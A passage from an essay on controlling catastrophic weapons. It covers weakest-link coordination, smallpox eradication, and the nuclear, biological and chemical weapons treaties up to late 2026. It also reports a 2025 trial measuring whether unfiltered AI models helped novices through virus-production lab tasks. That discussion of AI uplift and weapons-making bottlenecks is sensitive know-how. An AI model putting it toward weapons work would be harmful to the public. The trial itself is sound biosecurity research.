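| 1 in 10,000 | 55% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 39% |
| 1 in 10 | Almost 100% | 99.5% |

If the weapon is hard to use, the permissive state undoes very little, because the other states' controls still remove more than 99 per cent of the danger. But if it is so easy to use that one attempt in ten succeeds, cutting the number of attackers from 8,000 to 50 barely reduces the danger.

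Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent also assumes an easy weapon. In his five equally likely cases, one attacker can kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, so devastation would take 1,200, 120, 12, two or one successful attackers respectively. If all 8,000 attackers succeeded, civilization would be devastated in all five cases, and halving their number to 4,000 would not change that. Bostrom's figure is above zero because he considers a wider range of possibilities.

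Cutting the number of attackers from 8,000 to 50 has a larger effect. Fifty attackers who each kill a million or ten million people fall short of devastation, which rules out two of the five cases. So even on Bostrom's assumptions, confining the danger to a single permissive state would remove two-fifths of the risk of devastation. The remaining risk would be large, but the other states' controls would not have been pointless.

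The estimate also changes when most attempts fail. In the top row of the table, halving the number of attackers cuts the risk from 0.8 per cent to 0.4. Programmes that vet laboratory staff or draw people away from violent groups are therefore much more useful against a difficult weapon than the figure of 5 or 10 per cent suggests.

### Whether a weakest-link good needs coercion

Even if displacement is complete, so that safety follows the minimum rule, others may not need to force the weakest state to do more. Hirshleifer argued that people are less likely to provide too little of a weakest-link good than of an ordinary one. A citizen of Anarchia who builds a low dike can't rely on the neighbours' high ones, because the sea will come over the low one and flood everyone. Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may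 depend on each person doing their duty.

Cornes and Hartley analyze what happens when each participant does what is best for itself. Every state has a level of safety it would choose if all the others matched it. If the lowest effort among the others is below that level, the state's best response is to match that effort, since any more would be wasted. If the others all do more, the state stops at its preferred level. Any common level from zero up to the lowest preferred level is therefore stable once every state has reached it. With preferred levels of 10, 10 and 3, the three states could settle at any common level from 0 to 3.

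The states may therefore fail to coordinate and settle for weaker controls than they would all prefer, or one state that prefers weak controls may keep the level low for everyone. In laboratory experiments, economists have mostly studied the first problem.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) reported encouraging early results. Players who moved one after another behaved as the theory predicted, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule. Players who chose at the same time made only partial progress towards the ideal. These groups had two players each, and larger groups turned out to behave very differently.

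*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment. Each player picked a whole number from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone had picked, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7 and 70 cents if everyone picked 1, but a player who picked 7 while somebody else picked 1 earned only 10 cents. Groups of 14 to 16 quickly settled on the worst stable outcome, in which everyone picks 1. Pairs who kept the same partner reached the best one, in which both pick 7.

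The size of the group matters because a high number pays only if every other player picks one too. If a player is choosing between 7 and 1 and expects each of the others to pick one of those numbers, choosing 7 earns 60 cents more than choosing 1 when all the others choose 7, and 60 cents less when any of them doesn't. Choosing 7 is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all the others will choose it is above 50 per cent. With one partner, the player needs to be just over 50 per cent sure of that person. With 14 others, the player must be about 95 per cent sure of each, and with 194 others, about 99.6 per cent. Even if each step up were worth a hundred times its cost instead of twice, a player facing 194 others would have to be nearly 98 per cent sure of each.

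Setting a good example doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013) let one player in each group of four choose publicly before the rest. Some groups did much better as a result, but most still did badly, which they attribute more to the leaders than to the followers. A state that adopts strict controls first and hopes others will copy it takes a similar risk.

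Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reviewed the experiments and were more hopeful. Groups do better when the best outcome pays more, when effort costs less, when they play for longer, and when players can talk to each other first. They think failure to coordinate is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Governments can talk to each other, and they deal with the same partners for decades. But players in a laboratory can learn from bad rounds and try again, and governments might not get a second chance if they failed to contain a deadly enough weapon.

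Riedl and colleagues tested letting players choose whom to deal with. Their groups had 8 or 24 members and played 30 rounds. Under the ordinary rules, groups of 8 sometimes reached the best outcome and groups of 24 never did. When two players interacted only if both agreed, groups of both sizes quickly reached the best outcome and stayed there. Players who made a high effort refused to deal with those who didn't, even though having fewer partners lowered their own earnings. The excluded players then raised their effort, and exclusion became unnecessary. Overall earnings were 40 to 60 per cent higher than without the choice of partners.

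Exclusion in this experiment works much like the trade and travel restrictions that supporters of treaties propose, and no central authority has to impose it. But the game was easier than the real problem in two ways. A player who cut off a careless partner was completely safe from them, while no country can be so sure of keeping out a pathogen. All the players also had the same payoffs, so nobody preferred a low level of effort. The experiment is good evidence that exclusion can solve a problem of trust, but it provides little evidence about whether exclusion would work on a government that rejects surveillance on principle.

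In *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, Caparrós and Finus mathematically model cooperation among states that want different things. They show that identical states don't need an agreement, because each one's own interest leads it to the best common level. When states differ and can't pay one another, no coalition that improves on what they would do separately is stable. If the members share the gains through well-designed payments, a useful coalition can hold together without force. But the differences between states that make a coalition stable also leave it little to gain, and coalitions with a lot to gain tend to be unstable even with payments.

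### Smallpox eradication

The campaign against smallpox was the most important real test of voluntary cooperation on a weakest-link good. A single country where the disease survived could reinfect all the others, so every country had to eliminate it. The last natural case was in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the world free of smallpox on 8 May 1980. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, the disease had killed 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century. Foreign donors paid $98 million towards eradication, and the countries where the disease was still present paid $200 million. The United States, the largest donor, recovers its contribution every 26 days through savings on vaccination and health care.

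Barrett (2007) estimates in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that the global benefits of eradicating smallpox were more than 400 times the costs. Some countries couldn't eliminate the disease on their own, so success depended on help from others. The programme struggled to raise money even though donors had a great deal to gain, and Barrett concludes that it very nearly failed. According to the WHO team that ran the programme, it had barely enough money to keep going even in the final years.

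*Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a paper that looks for lessons for malaria, quotes D. A. Henderson, who directed the smallpox campaign. He said that, with few exceptions, the affected countries spent little more on eradicating smallpox than they had been spending on controlling it. Much of the gain came from making better use of health workers who had been achieving very little. A permissive state may likewise have police and inspectors who could enforce controls if somebody trained and organized them.

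The Global Policy essay concludes that a global sovereign with coercive powers isn't essential, because strong public opinion could push governments to pay for shared goods. The world did eradicate smallpox without a global authority, but public opinion did not produce reliable funding even for such a bargain. The campaign mostly lacked dependable funding, so the power to tax donors would have helped it more than the power to invade the countries that still had smallpox.

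Containing a weapon would be harder than eradicating smallpox. A country that was slow to eliminate smallpox delayed success for everyone, but it didn't undo what the others had achieved. The campaign against polio has suffered much longer delays. *Challenges to global measles eradication* noted in 2017 that an effort planned for 12 years was nearing the end of its third decade. A permissive state that took thirty years to control a pandemic weapon might cause the catastrophe in the meantime. Countries could also stop vaccinating once smallpox was eradicated, whereas controls on a weapon have to continue for as long as people know how to make it. And no one was trying to start new smallpox outbreaks in the country with the weakest vaccination programme.

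### Whether destruction is getting easier

All of this would matter much less if individuals never gained the power to kill on a massive scale. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) says many people in the technology world believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes and computer hacking. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

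Hanson quotes two other writers who had looked for a trend in how much damage individuals or small groups can do. Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg plotted an index of how lethal weapons have been through history, and it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heaviest weapons needed large teams to support them. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do. If that is right, states' weapons became far more powerful while the power of individuals hardly changed, so there is no general rule that destructive power eventually reaches everyone.

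Kelly's version is difficult to check. In 2015 a co-pilot killed 149 other people by deliberately crashing an airliner, which no ancient Roman could have done, but a Roman arsonist might have burned down much of a city. Sandberg's finding is more solid, though it mostly concerns weapons whose damage depends on how much the attacker can build or buy. A contagious pathogen is different because its victims spread it. Bostrom's hypothesis concerns an invention that nobody has made yet. The record would look just as flat whether that invention was close or never coming, so it is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

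Hanson also worries that, as lawyers say, bad cases make bad law. A system of government designed around one extreme and unlikely disaster may work badly the rest of the time, and people can imagine equally extreme disasters caused by too much government. He doesn't oppose governance as such, and would give priority to making it work better, so that people could have more of its benefits with less of the harm.

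Sceptics can also point out that few people want mass death for its own sake. Most violent groups want something that killing a billion people wouldn't get them, such as territory, money or the release of prisoners, and governments can bargain with many of these groups or deter them. The few people who do want mass death must also be able to cause it. If one person in a million were willing, one in a thousand were able, and willingness and ability were unrelated, the world would contain about eight people who were both. A permissive state of 50 million would have a one-in-twenty chance of containing even one of them, so its lax policing would usually make no difference.

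That is a serious answer to the claim that one permissive state is enough. Its weak points are the two guesses and the assumption that willingness and ability are unrelated. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, so the same person is sometimes both willing and able, in that case in a state with strong policing. The "one in a thousand" would also rise if a technology gave ordinary people abilities that previously took years of training.

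### A trial with 153 novices

Many people expect artificial intelligence to do that for biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading AI models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

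The participants worked on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not significant. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors.

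The laboratory was like a permissive state with good facilities in that participants had the equipment and materials and nobody was trying to stop them. Even so, 94 per cent of them did not complete the core tasks. The tasks were also easier than real weapon-making would be, because Hong and colleagues had separated the steps, simplified some of them and provided the laboratory. This is good evidence that hands-on skill was still a barrier in 2025, and that moving to a country with lax rules would not have been enough to make a beginner dangerous. However, if 6 per cent of 8,000 willing attackers could learn a dangerous skill in eight weeks, nearly 500 people would have it.

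The trial is weaker evidence that AI made no difference. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

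More importantly, Hong and colleagues tested mid-2025 models, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They expect people to get better at using AI, and they mention that newer models trained for biology make fewer of the errors that held their participants back. Tools that automate laboratory work could also reduce the need for practical skill.

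If such tools raised the share of people with the necessary ability from one in a thousand to one in ten, the sceptics' figure of eight people would rise to 800. The permissive state of 50 million people, which probably had none of them before, would have about five.

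## What treaties against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have achieved

Governments came closest to creating a global authority over a weapon in 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. They failed and have since relied on treaties among sovereign states. Three of these treaties cover nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and they differ widely in how much inspection they involve and in their results.

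### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from mining uranium to making fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium). It would license states to run less dangerous facilities, and its inspectors would have wide rights of access.

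Most of this came from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which Robert Oppenheimer and a few other advisers had written for the American government that spring. They thought inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to work out what a state meant to do with any enrichment plant it could lawfully own. If only the Authority could own such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The report also recommended spreading the Authority's plants among many countries, so that a state that seized those on its territory would gain no great lead and the others would have time to respond.

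Baruch added a demand that penalties be fixed in advance for offences such as making a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after the system of control was working.

The Soviet Union objected to almost every part of Baruch's plan. Inspectors would enter Soviet territory while the Americans still had their bombs. The United States and its friends would have a majority in the Authority, and without a veto the Soviet Union would have no protection against that majority. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. The Americans saw no way to check that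 everyone had complied. That July, during the negotiations, the United States carried out two atomic tests at Bikini Atoll. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan needed Soviet consent to take effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have succeeded. Some blame Baruch, because his demand on the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) portrays Stalin as determined to have his own bomb, for which he had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government was willing to take the risks that the other required. These explanations are compatible, and all of them involve the difficulty of moving to international control. Even if both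 sides would have been safer under the Authority, one side had to give up an advantage before knowing whether the Authority would work.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allowed the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China to keep their nuclear weapons because they had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967, but it required them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology, under inspection. Almost every state has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three have nuclear weapons.

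The inspections, known as safeguards, work much like an audit. A member without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares the records with its own measurements to check whether any material is missing. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough to make a bomb.

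Controls on nuclear weapons can work because every bomb needs fissile material, which is hard to make. Rich uranium ore turned out to be common, though American officials in the 1940s had hoped it would stay scarce. Enrichment is the difficult step. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb needs, and raising that share to about 90 per cent takes an industrial plant and years of work. Plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to separate it from spent fuel. A state that wants either material has to build large facilities and buy specialized parts, which inspectors and intelligence agencies can look for.

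An audit covers only what a state declares, however. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and ask for much more information. States can choose whether to accept it. The agency also depends on tips. An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the American, British and French governments exposed a second one near Qom in 2009.

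### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that by the 1970s there might be fifteen, twenty or twenty-five. More than sixty years later there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory, and Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil and Argentina stopped work that might have led to a bomb.

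It is difficult to say how much of this the treaty achieved. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and many of the states he had in mind were capable of building a bomb but had not decided to. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection. In the 1970s the United States threatened to withdraw support from South Korea and Taiwan if they continued their nuclear weapons programmes. Sweden had largely given up its programme before the treaty took effect. Brazil and Argentina began inspecting each other's nuclear sites in 1991, several years before either joined the NPT, a good example of the mutual restraint that Deudney favours.

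The treaty probably still helped. A government that gives up the bomb wants to know that its neighbours have given it up too, and safeguards provide some assurance that they have. North Korea is the only state that joined the treaty and later built a weapon. But governments that expected to want a bomb had good reason to stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, so the members' good record partly reflects which states chose to join.

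### North Korea and the Khan network

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors' first measurements suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, but suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. The next year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, declared that it was leaving the treaty immediately, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. The Security Council imposed no penalty until after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006.

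Inspectors detected the discrepancy fourteen years before North Korea's test, which gave other states plenty of time to act. But they never found a penalty that was both severe enough to work and acceptable to everyone whose help they needed. China feared a collapse on its border, and a war would have exposed millions of people in Seoul to North Korean artillery fire.

North Korea also had help from a private supplier. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company in the 1970s and took the company's centrifuge designs home. After helping to build Pakistan's bomb, he sold enrichment equipment and know-how to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His associates made parts in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai, among other places. In October 2003 American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which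 gave up its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

The Khan network shows that export controls on nuclear equipment can fail even in countries that have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, if officials don't recognize what is being shipped. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 two months after Khan's confession, partly to close such gaps. But all of Khan's known customers were governments. Even with Khan willing to supply the designs, a centrifuge plant was too large a project for the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

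### Iran and the treaty in late 2026

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in. Their strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. In the last quarter before the board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

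The main worry is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the agency hasn't been able to verify since the bombing. It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten times what the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb, although Iran would have to enrich it further to reach the usual weapons grade. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran had also just told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan when the war began. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day of the first strikes and had to cancel. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

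Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes that a second war began on 28 February 2026 and that attacks again hit nuclear facilities. Iran now refuses to discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and wants assurances that nobody will misuse what the inspectors learn. Iran has an obvious interest in making this argument, but any inspected state could have the same fear, because an attacker could use a list of sensitive sites to choose targets. Military attacks destroyed plants that inspectors had only recorded, but they also left other governments knowing much less about what remains.

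Formal penalties have been slow. The IAEA board must by law report a breach to the Security Council, but it put this off in June 2025 to give Iran more time, and again that September, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026). It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, the first such report in 20 years, according to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council* lists China and Russia among those opposed. Both can veto any new penalty in the Council.

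The UN sanctions on Iran were an earlier penalty designed to avoid the veto. When the Security Council suspended them under the 2015 nuclear deal, it arranged for them to return 30 days after a complaint unless it voted to keep them suspended, so no state could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism, and the sanctions came back on 28 September 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, Iran responded by saying it would suspend a new arrangement for cooperating with the inspectors. Russia and China considered the restoration invalid, so enforcement still depended on whether states were willing to apply the sanctions.

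At the time, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would not leave the NPT. By November 2026 members of parliament were debating withdrawal, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the leadership, RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reported.

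The dispute also spoiled the treaty's review conference in New York, where diplomats from 130 states met for four weeks in April and May 2026. It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the deadlock to a line in the draft stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping the line. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer included a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

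Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, takes the narrower view that review conferences shouldn't focus on regional issues, though they can't ignore them. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 also each broke down over a single regional issue. Yet six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found continuing divisions over all three parts of the original bargain (disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses). A failed conference doesn't release any member from the treaty, and several failed before 2015 too. The missing uranium is the more serious problem, because the treaty's value to other members depends on knowing where such material is.

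### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 goes further than the NPT by banning the weapons for everyone. Nearly 190 states belong to it. It has no inspectorate, and its support unit in Geneva has about four staff. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia did so in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

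The worst known breach of the Biological Weapons Convention was by the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. Within two years of signing, it had set up a new organization, Biopreparat, to develop biological weapons under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It produced smallpox virus for use as a weapon, although the Soviet Union had been a major donor of vaccine to the smallpox eradication campaign.

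In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union the following year of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention, but no outside body had the right to visit the site, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments understood the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

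The Soviet Union ran one of the largest secret weapons programmes in history for almost two decades under a treaty that banned it. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Inspections might have corrected that belief and made it harder for the Soviet Union to cheat.

In the 1990s members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to negotiate a protocol with declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks stopped. It argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat, since a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons. It also argued that visits could expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make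 cheating riskier. The disagreement remains unresolved because nobody has tried such a system on a large scale.

### The working group in Geneva

In 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, which they hoped would finish by the end of 2025. It covers seven areas, including scientific developments, national laws, and compliance and verification. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had formally or provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text of the group's report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The United States and Iran had both asked for more time. Five working days remained, from 7 to 11 December.

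That percentage may overstate how close the group is to success. The group works by consensus, and if members reject the report as a whole, none of them is committed to the parts already accepted. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that raised objections in recent sessions. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as among the most contested questions. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their right to refuse dangerous exports. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, remained optimistic but warned that the whole process could collapse without agreement.

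Even if delegates agreed on the whole report, it would not create an inspectorate. It would recommend two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to help members with peaceful biology. Delegates were still negotiating what future discussions of verification should cover. Advice and assistance can help a willing government with weak laboratories, but they would not reveal a secret weapons programme like the Soviet Union's Biopreparat.

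Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, also points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared, and he credits much of this to the convention. It has surely made the weapons disreputable, since no government openly defends having them. But breaches are so hard to detect that the norm will look stronger than it is, as it did when the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after joining the convention.

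### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the strictest of the three treaties. It bans the weapons for everyone, and its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks military sites and civilian chemical plants. All but four states belong to it. Members may not sell certain chemicals to non-members, which gives a country with a chemical industry a reason to join, much as the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol did.

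Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared stockpiles, totalling about 72,000 tonnes. The United States and Russia had by far the most, and both missed their original deadlines by years. Inspectors watched the last of the declared weapons being destroyed in Kentucky in July 2023. No other treaty has eliminated so much of a whole class of weapons under international supervision.

A country that destroys all its declared chemical weapons may still have undeclared ones. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons. The following year, someone used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and Britain held the Russian state responsible. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. No member has ever used that right, perhaps because a search that found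 nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite retaliation.

The worst case is Syria, where a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus in August 2013. The United States threatened to bomb, Russia offered a deal, and within weeks Syria joined the convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country in June 2014, during a civil war, and other countries finished destroying them by January 2016, far more quickly than the American or Russian programme. The deal depended on the threat of force and on Russia's ability to put pressure on its ally.

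Syria had not declared all of its chemical weapons program. Government forces continued to use chlorine as a weapon, and in April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than eighty people. A joint team of the United Nations and the OPCW found the government responsible, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. No state has a veto in the OPCW, so other members had it create its own team to identify attackers. That team also blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for chemical attacks on civilians. Inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. They estimated that there might be over a hundred sites linked to the program, several times the number his government had declared.

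The Chemical Weapons Convention can forbid the use of chlorine as a weapon, but neither the treaty nor its inspectors can make chlorine scarce, because cities use it to clean drinking water.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Japan in the early 1990s had capable police, strict gun laws and one of the lowest crime rates in the world. Even so, the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo made nerve agents there and used them in several attacks. The sect had roughly ten thousand followers in Japan, including trained scientists, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In June 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 it released more on the Tokyo underground, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

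The sect bought its supplies through front companies, and ordinary chemical purchases aroused little suspicion. Japanese law had no specific ban on making sarin. Legal protections for religious organizations, introduced after the persecutions of the 1930s and 1940s, made the police cautious about investigating them. After the Matsumoto attack, the police concentrated on a local man whose wife was among the victims. By the end of 1994 they had found chemical traces near an Aum compound, and they planned large raids for 22 March. The sect expected a raid and attacked the underground two days before. Parliament banned the making and possession of sarin within weeks.

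None of this breached the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was not yet in force and which Japan ratified that September. Members must now make such acts a crime at home. Such a law would have closed one gap in Japan's national controls, but the others came from what the police noticed and whom they felt free to investigate. A global authority would have relied on the same police. Japan failed because nobody there expected a religious group to be making nerve gas, not because the state refused to act.

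The case also suggests that technical difficulty limited the deaths. Aum tried biological weapons first and released them several times without any known deaths. Its plan to produce sarin by the tonne failed, and the gas it released in the underground was impure and spread badly. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), concluded that groups would probably find chemical weapons easier to develop than biological ones. A rich organization with its own scientists and years to prepare killed about as many people as a gunman might. If the weapon had been easy to make, the same delay by the police could have allowed Aum to kill a large part of Tokyo's population.

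### Comparing the three weapons

| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Strong: enriched uranium and plutonium | Weak: most equipment has ordinary uses | Partial: some ingredients are rare, others are everywhere |
| How easily outsiders can detect a programme | Fairly easily, while it needs large plants | With great difficulty | Easily for stockpiles, with difficulty for small batches |
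| Military value | Very high, as a deterrent | Doubtful to most armies | Low against troops with protective gear |
| Capable actors | Nine states have them, and a few dozen more could probably build them | Many states, and possibly some groups | Most industrial states, and at least one sect |
| Routine international inspection | Mainly of members without the weapons | None | All members |
| Worst known breach | North Korea's bomb | The Soviet programme | Syria's attacks |

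States have disarmed most fully when the weapons were least useful to them. Gas masks and protective suits make chemical weapons much less effective in battle, and the governments that destroyed their stockpiles had other ways to defend themselves. Nuclear weapons are more valuable, so the five recognized nuclear powers have kept theirs, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has mostly succeeded in limiting how many other states have them. Much of that success came from the difficulty of producing fissile material. Biological weapons require no comparably scarce material, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale without being caught.

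A widely accessible destructive technology would combine the features in the table that make weapons hardest to control. Its ingredients would be as common as those of biological weapons and its programmes as hard to detect, and more actors would be capable of making it than any of the three. If armies had no use for it, governments would find it easy to ban, as they did with biological weapons, but would still have to find the individuals making it. If armies wanted it, the treaty would also face the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan.

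The comparison in the table can't show how much difference inspection makes, because three treaties are too few to separate the effects of four or five factors that vary together. For example, the chemical treaty has the most inspection and the most complete disarmament, but it also covers a weapon that most armies were ready to give up.

### What else explains the restraint

Most strategists think deterrence kept nuclear-armed states from attacking one another, and that did not require a treaty. American alliances gave Germany, Japan and South Korea much less reason to build a bomb. Technical difficulty stopped Aum from killing far more people. Luck also helped. At Sverdlovsk, the wind was blowing away from the centre of a city of more than a million people. If Pasechnik had not defected, Western governments might not have learned about Biopreparat until years later.

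Treaties could also afford to fail. North Korea is the only NPT member known to have gone on to build a bomb, which makes one such failure in 56 years. That is a good record for a weapon that its owner has not used. If each failure had meant catastrophe, one in 56 years would be a risk of almost 2 per cent a year, or about one in six per decade. The earlier calculation with 195 states aimed for 1 per cent a year. (A single event can't support a precise rate, of course, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.)

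The treaties' failures were also slow or limited in reach, so diplomats could argue, delay, impose sanctions and try again. Inspectors first had doubts about North Korea fourteen years before its first nuclear test. The Soviet biological weapons programme lasted nearly twenty years without starting a war. Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly, and each attack was a crime against the people nearby but did not endanger the rest of the world.

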